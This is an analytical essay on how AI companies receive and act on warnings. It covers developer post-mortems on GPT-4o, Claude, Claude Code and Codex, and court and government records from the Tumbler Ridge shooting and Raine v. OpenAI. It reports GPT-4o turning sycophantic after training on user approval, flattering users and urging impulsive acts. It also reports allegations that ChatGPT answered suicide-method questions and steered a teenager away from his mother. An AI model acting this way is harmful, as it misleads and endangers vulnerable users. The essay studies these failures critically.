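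Analyses of systems that have had no accident also produce many findings. At the 2025 workshop, a team from Airbus Protect and the Czech Technical University in Prague reported an STPA of a system for inspecting aircraft by drone. They identified 85 unsafe control actions and 327 loss scenarios, or nearly four scenarios for each action. Yuqing Wang identified 15 unsafe control actions in Britain's high-value payment system, with one or two scenarios each. The drone system may be more hazardous, but these totals also depend on how many people do the analysis and how long they spend on it.

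Another template would lead to different findings. An analyst using the framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) would sort the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and might record the same broken channel as a design flaw.

The faults may still be real. John Thomas, of MIT, reported that aviation regulators had applied STPA to systems already certified by standard methods and found catastrophic design flaws, including conditions in which both engines would shut down without any part failing. Thomas helped develop STPA and so has an interest in its success, but engineers can check a claim like this directly. A claim about missing feedback can also be checked if it is specific enough. In the health-care case, one could ask the hospitals whether anyone had received figures on how sick the enrolled patients were.

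The choice of incidents is a separate problem, because Walsh and Schulker selected cases with tangible harm or a near miss. That suits the aim of preventing harm, but to learn whether bad feedback makes harm more likely, one would also need products that did no harm and an estimate of how good their feedback was. If 90% of harmful products and 85% of harmless ones had a feedback fault, the fault would explain very little. Near misses help somewhat, because in some of them a warning may have arrived in time, but the analysts did not compare them with the other cases on this point.

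Kroll and colleagues describe a limit that affects all studies of risk reduction. Nobody can be sure that safeguards are the reason harm didn't happen, although everyone can see when they fail. A working feedback channel therefore gets little credit. Even a company that kept perfect records of its complaints would have to guess how many injuries it had prevented by acting on them.

Incident databases also rely heavily on the press. In *When AI Fails, What Works*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined three large collections of incidents reported in the news media, including the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. They used a language model to extract the responses to each incident and found explicit mitigation in 6,893 of the 9,705 articles, or about 71%. They had to add new categories for these responses, including "Avoidance & Denial". Their work shows that one can learn a lot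 from the press about what happened after an incident. It is much harder to learn from a news story what a company knew beforehand, unless a former employee talks or a court releases documents.

Safety engineers also criticize news coverage for leaving out systemic factors. *SIJOT STAMP-Informed Journalism Tool* (2025), a presentation by the consulting company msg Plaut, makes this complaint using the example of an accident on a travelling rollercoaster. An empty car on the same ride had hit a worker in 2022, after she entered a fenced-off area and the car did not stop automatically. If journalists leave out systemic factors, counting feedback faults from press reports would miss many of them. The CAST template has the opposite bias and leads analysts to find too many, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

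Kroll and colleagues write that in catastrophes such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people knew the risks beforehand but did not act on them. A few engineers had repeatedly warned that it was dangerous to launch Challenger below the temperature for which its rockets were designed. These warnings are strong evidence of unanswered feedback because they were specific and came before the launch. Hindsight can make a fainter warning seem more important than it was, so judging one also requires knowing how many equally serious warnings the managers received about things that turned out to be fine.

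Hindsight matters in the health-care case too. A count of chronic conditions is an obvious thing to monitor once somebody has shown that sicker Black patients were getting the same scores as healthier white ones, but before that the engineers would have had to pick it out from many possible measures.

A count of feedback faults across CAST analyses in other industries would provide a rough baseline, even with these biases, but the evidence here consists of individual cases. Mohammad Bakhtiari, of the health-care provider WellSpan, used CAST on radiation therapy incidents reported in the media and concluded that absent feedback loops and unclear roles contribute significantly to failures. His abstract gives no figures, and the incidents have the same press bias as the AI databases.

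Kroll and colleagues collect more cases under headings such as "No Bad News". At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a stress test showing that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. With the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s, operators and regulators ignored or discounted earlier incidents because of overconfidence in the design. These examples make it plausible that very different kinds of organisations mishandle warnings, but Kroll and colleagues used them to illustrate an argument and did not sample disasters at random.

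Defenders of CAST can reasonably reply that its purpose is learning, not measuring frequencies. An analyst who finds a missing channel can recommend adding it without knowing how many other companies lack one. Leveson designed STAMP partly to get away from probabilistic risk assessment. For someone trying to prevent the next accident, a list with a few unnecessary improvements is much better than a list that omits a vital one.

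I find no fault with this as a defence of CAST, but it undercuts any attempt to use CAST results as evidence of frequency.

The reply also has a drawback, because every new channel takes staff time, and a company that can improve only one thing needs some idea of which faults do the most harm. Kroll and colleagues mention a related dispute between the sociologist Charles Perrow and researchers on highly reliable organisations over whether added controls help or merely add complexity and therefore risk. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who holds that a control can help if analysts derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model.

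Researchers could test the claim of recurrence more directly by defining a feedback fault in advance and having several people independently look for it in the same incidents. With thousands of reports, they would probably want a language model to do much of the reading. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether language models classify incidents the way human experts do. The pilot, meant to prepare for a larger study, used 10 reports from the AI Incident Database, with at least one from each of seven areas of risk. Even an accurate classifier could only find feedback faults that the reports describe, so a count would also need records from inside the companies.

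## Developers' own post-mortems

Companies occasionally publish such records themselves as post-mortems, which explain what went wrong with a product and how the staff found out. Software companies often write them after outages. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have also written some about models that began to behave worse. Neither company uses CAST's vocabulary in them, so calling a signal "misread" or "delayed" is an interpretation of what the company wrote.

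### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT's users give to answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

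These clicks went into the training process without passing through the support agents, reviewers and product team who would normally handle a complaint. Approval counted as a sign of quality in training, and no one checked why users approved.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with other users'. The results were favourable. However, this was a weak check on a model that OpenAI had trained partly to earn thumbs-up, because neither the training nor the test could distinguish answers that pleased users from answers that were good for them.

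The other checks also missed the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model without users, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, and its guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process did not test for sycophancy.

Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off". According to OpenAI, the testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The company had to choose between their doubts and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

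Before launch, OpenAI received the testers' warning but misread it, giving more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI does not say how often testers had raised similar doubts about versions that turned out fine, so it is hard to judge how reasonable that choice looked at the time.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

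Users' complaints helped to end the problem that their clicks had helped to cause, because the complaints contained more information. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that OpenAI's most vocal users objected right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Anyone who read that exchange could see what was wrong. The staff also had a recent change to suspect and an older version to go back to.

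According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the older version that OpenAI restored was an update from late March, one of those that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose that update's gains in maths, science and coding. The company had dealt with the April update by withdrawing it, but had not resolved the broader problem of sycophancy.

### Claude's three bugs in 2025

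Anthropic took much longer to respond to complaints about Claude in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to bugs in the systems that run the models.

On 5 August, a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. Users began reporting worse answers early that month, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

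A hypothetical example shows why this would be difficult. Suppose that users give a thumbs-down to 1% of normal answers and 5% of faulty ones. If 0.8% of answers are faulty, the overall rate rises from 1% to about 1.03%, which nobody would notice. Many complaints are also wrong. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of a decline often turn out to be unfounded.

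Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other could make a model discard the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the original bug much worse. At its peak on 31 August, that bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. In the invented example, the thumbs-down rate would now be 1.64%, a clear rise.

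Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect them to that day's change. The reports were confusing because each bug produced different symptoms at a different rate. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic had opened an investigation by late August, roughly three weeks after the first complaints. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so a complaint on social media gave them little to work with unless the user also sent in the conversation. These rules protect users, though, and most would probably not want Anthropic to drop them.

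User reports became more useful once the engineers knew what to look for. They found the discarded-word bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. They then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and reversed the change in that model too on 12 September.

Anthropic fixed the wrong-character bug in Sonnet 4 on 2 September, but had probably fixed it in Opus 4.1 five days earlier. A notice that Willison quotes describes 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1, which ended on 28 August when Anthropic reversed an update. The dates match those of the wrong-character bug, so this was probably the same fault.

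### Claude Code in 2026

The next spring, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained of another decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, again identifies three causes, this time in the product built around the models.

The earliest problem began after some users complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, which in its tests had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, and after more complaints it reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic may have heard about the long waits first because users notice them at once, whereas a programmer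 may not discover a poor piece of code for days.

On 26 March Anthropic made a change intended to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour away. A bug made the program clear it on every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

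Anthropic called these idle sessions a corner case. Willison, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), wrote that he had 11 of them open and probably spent more time in them than in new sessions. He is one heavy user, but his habits suggest that a company should be careful about assuming its staff use a product the way its customers do.

The third cause was an instruction, added on 16 April, that limited how much Claude wrote between steps and in its final answers. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, so they removed the instruction on 20 April.

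| Fault at Anthropic | Began | Fixed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; on every platform by 18 September | 30 days to the first release of the fix |
| Wrong characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Discarded words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 days |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
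| Lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Limits on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic says it began looking into the 2026 reports in early March. At first, it says, they were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither evaluations nor internal use reproduced the faults. It had given almost the same explanation seven months earlier, when it also announced more sensitive evaluations. The same difficulty therefore delayed the response to two different sets of faults. Anthropic may still have learned from the first set, because the 2025 evaluations were for detecting whether a model was running correctly, and it says the models were running correctly in 2026.

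### Codex and the search for a cause

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI handled complaints in a similar case involving Codex, its programming agent. Public reports of worse performance had increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. The team saw no immediate evidence of worse performance in its own use of Codex or in its main product figures, but in late October it announced an investigation and assigned some of its best engineers to it full time.

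The team rebuilt the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. The team also moved OpenAI's employees onto the same setup as customers and began sorting through more than 100 issues a day. A small group spent a week proposing causes and testing each one.

OpenAI found several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. Codex lost accuracy when it summarised a long conversation several times to save space. A bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

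Users had also complained that tasks took too long, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model kept retrying tasks and allowing more time for each attempt, which may explain the complaints. The measurements and the complaints may both have been correct, because individual responses can arrive faster while the whole task takes longer.

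The team did not find one large fault that would explain a steady decline. It thought the model's behaviour had shifted over time. It also noted that users' setups had become more complicated, so some complaints may have reflected a change in how people used Codex. A company that assumed every rise in complaints meant a broken model would waste a lot of effort, but here the engineers also found real bugs that had not shown up in their usual figures.

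### Speed and causes

The four cases differ greatly in how long it took to get from a complaint to a remedy.

| Case | First outside signal | First internal recognition | First mitigation | Full fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Complaints on release, about 25 April | Testers' doubts before launch; clear by 27 April | New system prompt late on 27 April | Rollback complete about 29 April, to a version that was also sycophantic |
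| Claude, 2025 | Early August | Investigation in late August | 28 August, for Opus 4.1 | By 18 September |
| Claude Code, 2026 | By early March | Investigation in early March | Clearer display of the reasoning setting, date not given; default restored on 7 April | 20 April |
| Codex, 2025 | Around mid-September | Investigation announced in late October | Within about a week | No single cause found; some fixes still to come on 31 October |

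The GPT-4o fault was easier to deal with than Anthropic's faults. OpenAI had just made one large update, the flattery was obvious, and the previous version was available. Anthropic's faults affected different groups of users at different times, and the complaints did not point to one cause. OpenAI's quick response to the GPT-4o complaints therefore does not show that it generally listens better than Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex team took over a month to open an investigation.

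As with the health-care risk score, slow recognition prolonged the bugs in Claude but did not cause them. With GPT-4o and Claude Code's lower reasoning setting, each company's use of feedback helped cause the problem. A count of incidents "caused by" poor feedback would have to separate the problems it helped cause from those it only prolonged.

The speed of a fix also depends on what a company has to change. OpenAI could alter GPT-4o's system prompt in an evening and restore the old model in a day, but removing a habit from future models can take much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. In November 2025 users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked the model's verbal habits and, at a safety researcher's request, included the word "goblin". Its use had risen by 175%, which did not look alarming at the time. Months later they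 traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked it up too. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress it. This habit was mostly harmless, but a dangerous one could reach the next model in the same way if its developers found the cause too late.

### The limits of self-published post-mortems

Post-mortems are valuable because they contain information almost nobody outside the company has. Without them, outsiders would have had trouble learning that OpenAI favoured the results of an A/B test over its testers' doubts, or how an internal experiment at Anthropic hid a bug. But a company chooses what goes into its post-mortem, and can change that choice within days. OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Willison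 had criticised that statement as relatively thin, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* he compared the longer account that followed to a good post-mortem of an outage. If OpenAI had stopped after the first statement, the most useful evidence about its decision might have stayed private.

OpenAI's longer account is also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy, apparently before the launch. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, unless the discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the people who approved the launch knew about the discussion, it is more accurate to say that they did not act on the feedback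 than that they misread it. OpenAI's account also starts with the April update, although the journalists report that Altman and other leaders had received strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did.

Before Anthropic's 2026 post-mortem, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published a detailed complaint about Claude Code. The technology site LeadDev reported that it drew on 6,852 session files. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News in early April, under the name bcherny. He attributed much of what she had found to changed settings and to reasoning that the program now hid. He also asked other users for examples, and one sent him five conversations.

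Cherny read them and found that this user already had the higher reasoning setting, so the lower default could not be the explanation. In the turns where Claude had invented facts, it had done no reasoning. He suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason, and said his team was investigating. This was a good example of feedback correcting a controller's process model. But Anthropic did not list that feature among the three causes in its post-mortem. The investigators may have ruled it out, and the user reported similar trouble after switching it off, but Anthropic did not explain what they found.

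Companies also have an interest in which explanation people believe. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026), *Fortune* reporter Beatrice Nolan described speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened Claude to save it. Anthropic denied this, and its post-mortems give specific technical causes instead. Those causes are plausible, and several would have been odd ways to save money, but readers have to take the company's word that the list is complete. A company's public statements during an incident can also be a poor guide to what its engineers are doing. Nolan reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, though by its own later account it had been investigating since early March.

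Neither OpenAI's account of GPT-4o nor Anthropic's account of Claude gives the number of complaints the company received, the share that reached engineers, or the time each hand-off took. Without these figures, nobody can work out how much of the delay came from too few reports and how much from the way staff handled them.

Most incidents probably get no such account. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it did not typically share this much technical detail. After users reported that their Codex allowances were running out too quickly, OpenAI posted a status notice of a few sentences, blaming fraud-prevention systems that had wrongly limited some accounts. It did not explain how the reports had reached the engineers. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, a customer who complained had to reproduce the problem, use the feedback command and open a support request, and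 later could not tell whether OpenAI had fixed anything.

Developers tend to write post-mortems for the incidents people talk about. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that OpenAI explained the behavior because enough people were discussing it. Post-mortems are therefore a biased sample for studying feedback, since they mostly cover faults that users had noticed and complained about loudly.

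## Flagged conversations in court and government records

When a chatbot's user has died or killed someone, lawsuits by families and questions from governments usually produce records beyond the company's own account. These records cover warnings that incident post-mortems mostly leave out. Users who are planning violence or suicide are unlikely to complain about the product, so the first warning often comes when the company's own software flags a conversation as dangerous.

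Two cases involving ChatGPT have left fairly detailed records. In one, OpenAI banned a user who killed eight people about eight months later. In the other, a 16-year-old boy died by suicide after OpenAI's software allegedly flagged hundreds of his messages.

### From a flag to a decision

Companies handle such conversations through a trust-and-safety pipeline that starts with automated detection. A classifier, a program that sorts text or images into categories, scores messages for content such as self-harm and violence. If the scores are high enough, a human reviewer reads more of the conversation and checks it against the company's rules. The company has a different threshold for each action. Breaking the rules is usually enough for a ban, but the company needs evidence that somebody is in danger before it reports a user to the police.

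Reviewers can often ban an account themselves or recommend a report to the police. Changing the product is normally another team's job, so somebody has to notice that the chatbot answered badly and tell that team. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, about the company's review of one flagged account. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to refer the account to the police. Neither question is about what ChatGPT said. OpenAI may have a separate process for reviewing ChatGPT's replies, but O'Leary did not describe one.

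The threshold for calling the police is hard to set because violent plans are so rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack. A classifier flags 90 of them, along with 1 in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 harmless people, many of them perhaps writing fiction. If reviewers refer 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the harmless users, the police receive reports on 72 planners and 100 harmless people. With a stricter threshold, reviewers might refer 40% of the planners and 0.1% of the harmless users, or 36 and 10 people. The police would then receive reports on 90 fewer harmless people, but 36 more planners would go unreported.

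One missed attack doesn't prove that a company set its threshold for reporting users badly, unless we also know what became of the others its reviewers decided not to report.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. A later lawsuit, quoted in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning". According to O'Leary, reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it. OpenAI did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

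On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI discovered the killer's second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. Its system for recognising banned users who came back had not caught her. The company passed the account to the police when it found it.

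The ban therefore blocked one account but left its user able to use another. It may also have made her harder to monitor, because reviewers who had read the first account's conversations had no reason to connect them with the second account. The developer did not learn of the link between the accounts until after the shooting.

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had since made its criteria for referral more flexible and that, under the new criteria, it would report the June account to the police. In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, she said OpenAI had worked with outside experts on those criteria "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and might have reported this one in time. O'Leary gave no exact date, so this is only a possibility. Still, it suggests that a company that changes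 its threshold should recheck recent cases that fell below the old one.

### Competing accounts of the decision

Seven families sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in April 2026, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigations team judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation.

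OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. They report to Kwon, as does the legal department. Kwon also denied that politics or public relations had played a part. NPR and The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) do not quote him on whether the investigators had recommended calling the police.

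One of the complaints makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but cannot yet prove. It also leaves open the possibility that someone under him made the decision. This is weaker evidence than a leaked email or sworn testimony, and Kwon's denial is specific enough that documents or witnesses could disprove it.

British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on 21 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province also alleges that reviewers recommended a referral and that OpenAI's leaders declined. The province may be relying on the same sources as the families, so its allegation is not necessarily independent evidence. Solomon gave a different account in April, saying that human assessors had chosen not to escalate the case to a police report, according to Narcity's *Ottawa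 to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*.

What went wrong depends on whose account is right. If the reviewers saw no imminent danger in the conversations, they misread the feedback, though many careful people might have done the same. If they recognised the danger and their superiors refused to act, the feedback went unanswered. Better training for reviewers might help, but only in the first case.

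### What a call to the police might have changed

In its complaint, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This is plausible because the police would have had eight months' notice, and they can do things a software company can't, such as visiting a home and asking about guns.

But after the call, the police also had to take a report about a chatbot conversation seriously, find legal grounds to act, and do something whose effect would last until February. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* mentions unanswered questions about earlier contact between the police and the family over mental health and firearms. Officers who knew the family might have understood at once why the report mattered, or they might already have done what they thought they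 could. The RCMP's investigation and a coroner's inquest may settle this.

So "could have prevented" seems fair, but the evidence doesn't support "would have prevented". The same is true of recognising the second account, which would have given OpenAI another chance to review the user's conversations. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether the second account's conversations contained anything more alarming than the first's.

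A change to ChatGPT itself is the hardest alternative to assess. The province alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts. If it did, and if reviewers had in June told people who could change the model, ChatGPT might have answered differently on the second account and in other users' conversations. But BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reported in February that OpenAI had not shared the conversations, including ChatGPT's replies, with the public or the Canadian government. In September the province said OpenAI had refused its request to see them.

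Without ChatGPT's replies, the province criticises the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. Tom's Hardware reports two of the province's points: that OpenAI told ChatGPT in the guidelines to "assume best intentions", and that it added a firm rule against violence only in December 2025. OpenAI also states there that its released models do not fully follow the guidelines, so they are evidence of what OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to do, but only weak evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to this user.

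### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their complaint describes what ChatGPT wrote in much more detail than the Tumbler Ridge complaints do, because the parents could quote from their son's chat history.

They allege that Adam told ChatGPT in December that he was having suicidal thoughts. By their account, it sometimes offered him crisis resources but often did not, and it answered questions about methods. He attempted suicide in March (Fortune, 2025).

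Tech Policy Press also quotes the parents' figures for OpenAI's moderation software. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. If these figures are right, a reviewer would have seen this conversation even if OpenAI had required a message to score above 90% before sending a conversation to human review.

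The complaint describes the tracking as happening in real time. However, anyone with a chat history could also score it afterwards using OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool for scoring text and images that OpenAI offers to outside developers. Scores calculated later would show only that OpenAI's systems could have produced the warning at the time, not that they did. OpenAI's internal logs should show when these scores were calculated.

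The software also appears to have missed the risk in Adam's final photograph. Courthouse News reports that, according to his parents, the photograph scored 0% for self-harm risk, although it related directly to his plan and followed months of conversation about suicide. The software may have judged the picture without considering the earlier messages. A person who had read them would have been far less likely to make that mistake.

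In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents describe a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". They also allege that ChatGPT drew Adam away from the people around him. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* relays an example in which ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to his mother about his pain. If this is accurate, ChatGPT made his family less likely to notice the danger, which made OpenAI's own flags more important.

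OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing of 25 November 2025 in which the company argued that the full chat history supported its position. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

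Both sides' figures could be correct, because a chatbot can direct a user to a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI's figure also supports part of the parents' case, since a product that repeatedly directs someone to seek help has presumably detected signs that he needs it. The disagreement is then more about whether the response was adequate than about whether a signal existed.

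Even if OpenAI is right that Adam's suicidal thoughts had nothing to do with ChatGPT, someone might have been able to prevent his death. A reviewer who read the flagged messages might have found a way to get him help.

### The missing route for self-harm

It is unclear whether any reviewer saw the messages. The published extracts from the complaint describe scores and flags but no human decision, whereas the Tumbler Ridge complaints are mainly about a human decision. The feedback went unanswered if a person read the flags and did not respond adequately, but it is closer to filtered feedback if the flags stayed in a database.

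A reviewer would have had few options in any case. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a brief news summary, OpenAI said after the lawsuit that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The Tumbler Ridge dispute is about whether a case met the threshold for referral. On this account, self-harm cases had no such threshold, so even a perfect classifier would not have led to a call to the police.

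Banning Adam's account would have stopped ChatGPT from giving him harmful answers, but it would also have ended the messages telling him to seek help, and he might have taken it as a rejection. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that his parents asked for age checks, parental controls, and for ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. An automatic stop would not depend on a reviewer seeing the conversation in time. No one can know whether it would have saved Adam, but it would have prevented at least some of the answers his parents object to.

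In their amended complaint of October 2025, Adam's parents allege that OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT's safeguards for conversations about self-harm in the months before he died, according to Ostrovsky (2025). If so, a reviewer's report would have had to persuade people with authority over the product to reverse a choice they had already made that affected him. The allegation does not establish what those people knew about flagged conversations at the time.

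### Whether the warnings reached the people who could change ChatGPT

In both cases, the public records do not show whether a flagged conversation reached a team that could retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. OpenAI has explained what it did with Van Rootselaar's account, and the plaintiffs have focused on the fact that OpenAI did not call the police, so neither side has had much reason to discuss what the training team heard.

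| Signal | Likely fault | Known action on the account | Known report to a team that could change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge: account flagged in June 2025 | Misread on OpenAI's account, unanswered on the plaintiffs' | Ban | None |
| Tumbler Ridge: link to the second account | Missing until after the shooting | None before the shooting | None |
| Raine: 377 flagged messages | Unanswered if a reviewer saw them, filtered if not | None | None |
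| Raine: final photograph | Missing, because the software scored it at 0% | None | None |

OpenAI changed its models during this period. Fortune reports that, when the Raines sued, the company said GPT-5 showed significant progress in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance. It had released GPT-5 earlier that month, nearly four months after Adam's death. The new rule against violence came in December 2025, about six months after the Tumbler Ridge ban. Flagged conversations may have contributed to either change, but the timing is equally consistent with OpenAI acting on research, press coverage or complaints from other users.

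Banning a user or calling the police does not change how ChatGPT answers other users, so this gap in the records matters if ChatGPT's answers encouraged Van Rootselaar. If the answers were harmless, the training team had nothing in them to fix, and the argument is rightly about contacting the police.

### Lawsuits as evidence

The Raines can quote what ChatGPT wrote but know little about what happened inside OpenAI, while the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make detailed claims about what happened there but have not seen the conversations. In both sets of complaints, the plaintiffs' lawyers selected the facts most damaging to OpenAI, and the company has replied with those most favourable to itself. O'Leary's letter deserves similar caution because she was writing to a minister whose government was considering new laws.

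Dates, quotations and message counts in a complaint are much safer to rely on than claims about motives, because the other side can easily check them and a lawyer who invents them takes a large risk. OpenAI and its critics agree that the software flagged Van Rootselaar's account, that people reviewed it, and that nobody told the police before the shooting. These points would be enough to establish that a warning existed, even if every disputed allegation were false.

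A judge's early rulings may not resolve much of what is in dispute. American courts generally assume that a plaintiff's factual claims are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so a lawsuit can survive that stage without the plaintiff proving them. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the first seven Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that British Columbia is a better place to hear them. The court could grant that request without considering who made the decision in June 2025. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by 18 September.

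The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how often feedback fails. Before the September filings, NPR counted more than 40 lawsuits against AI companies over harm involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT. But 37 of the lawsuits filed by early September, including the 30 new ones, concern the same shooting and the same decision about one account. Lawsuits, like accounts of past disasters, also leave out the warnings that worked.

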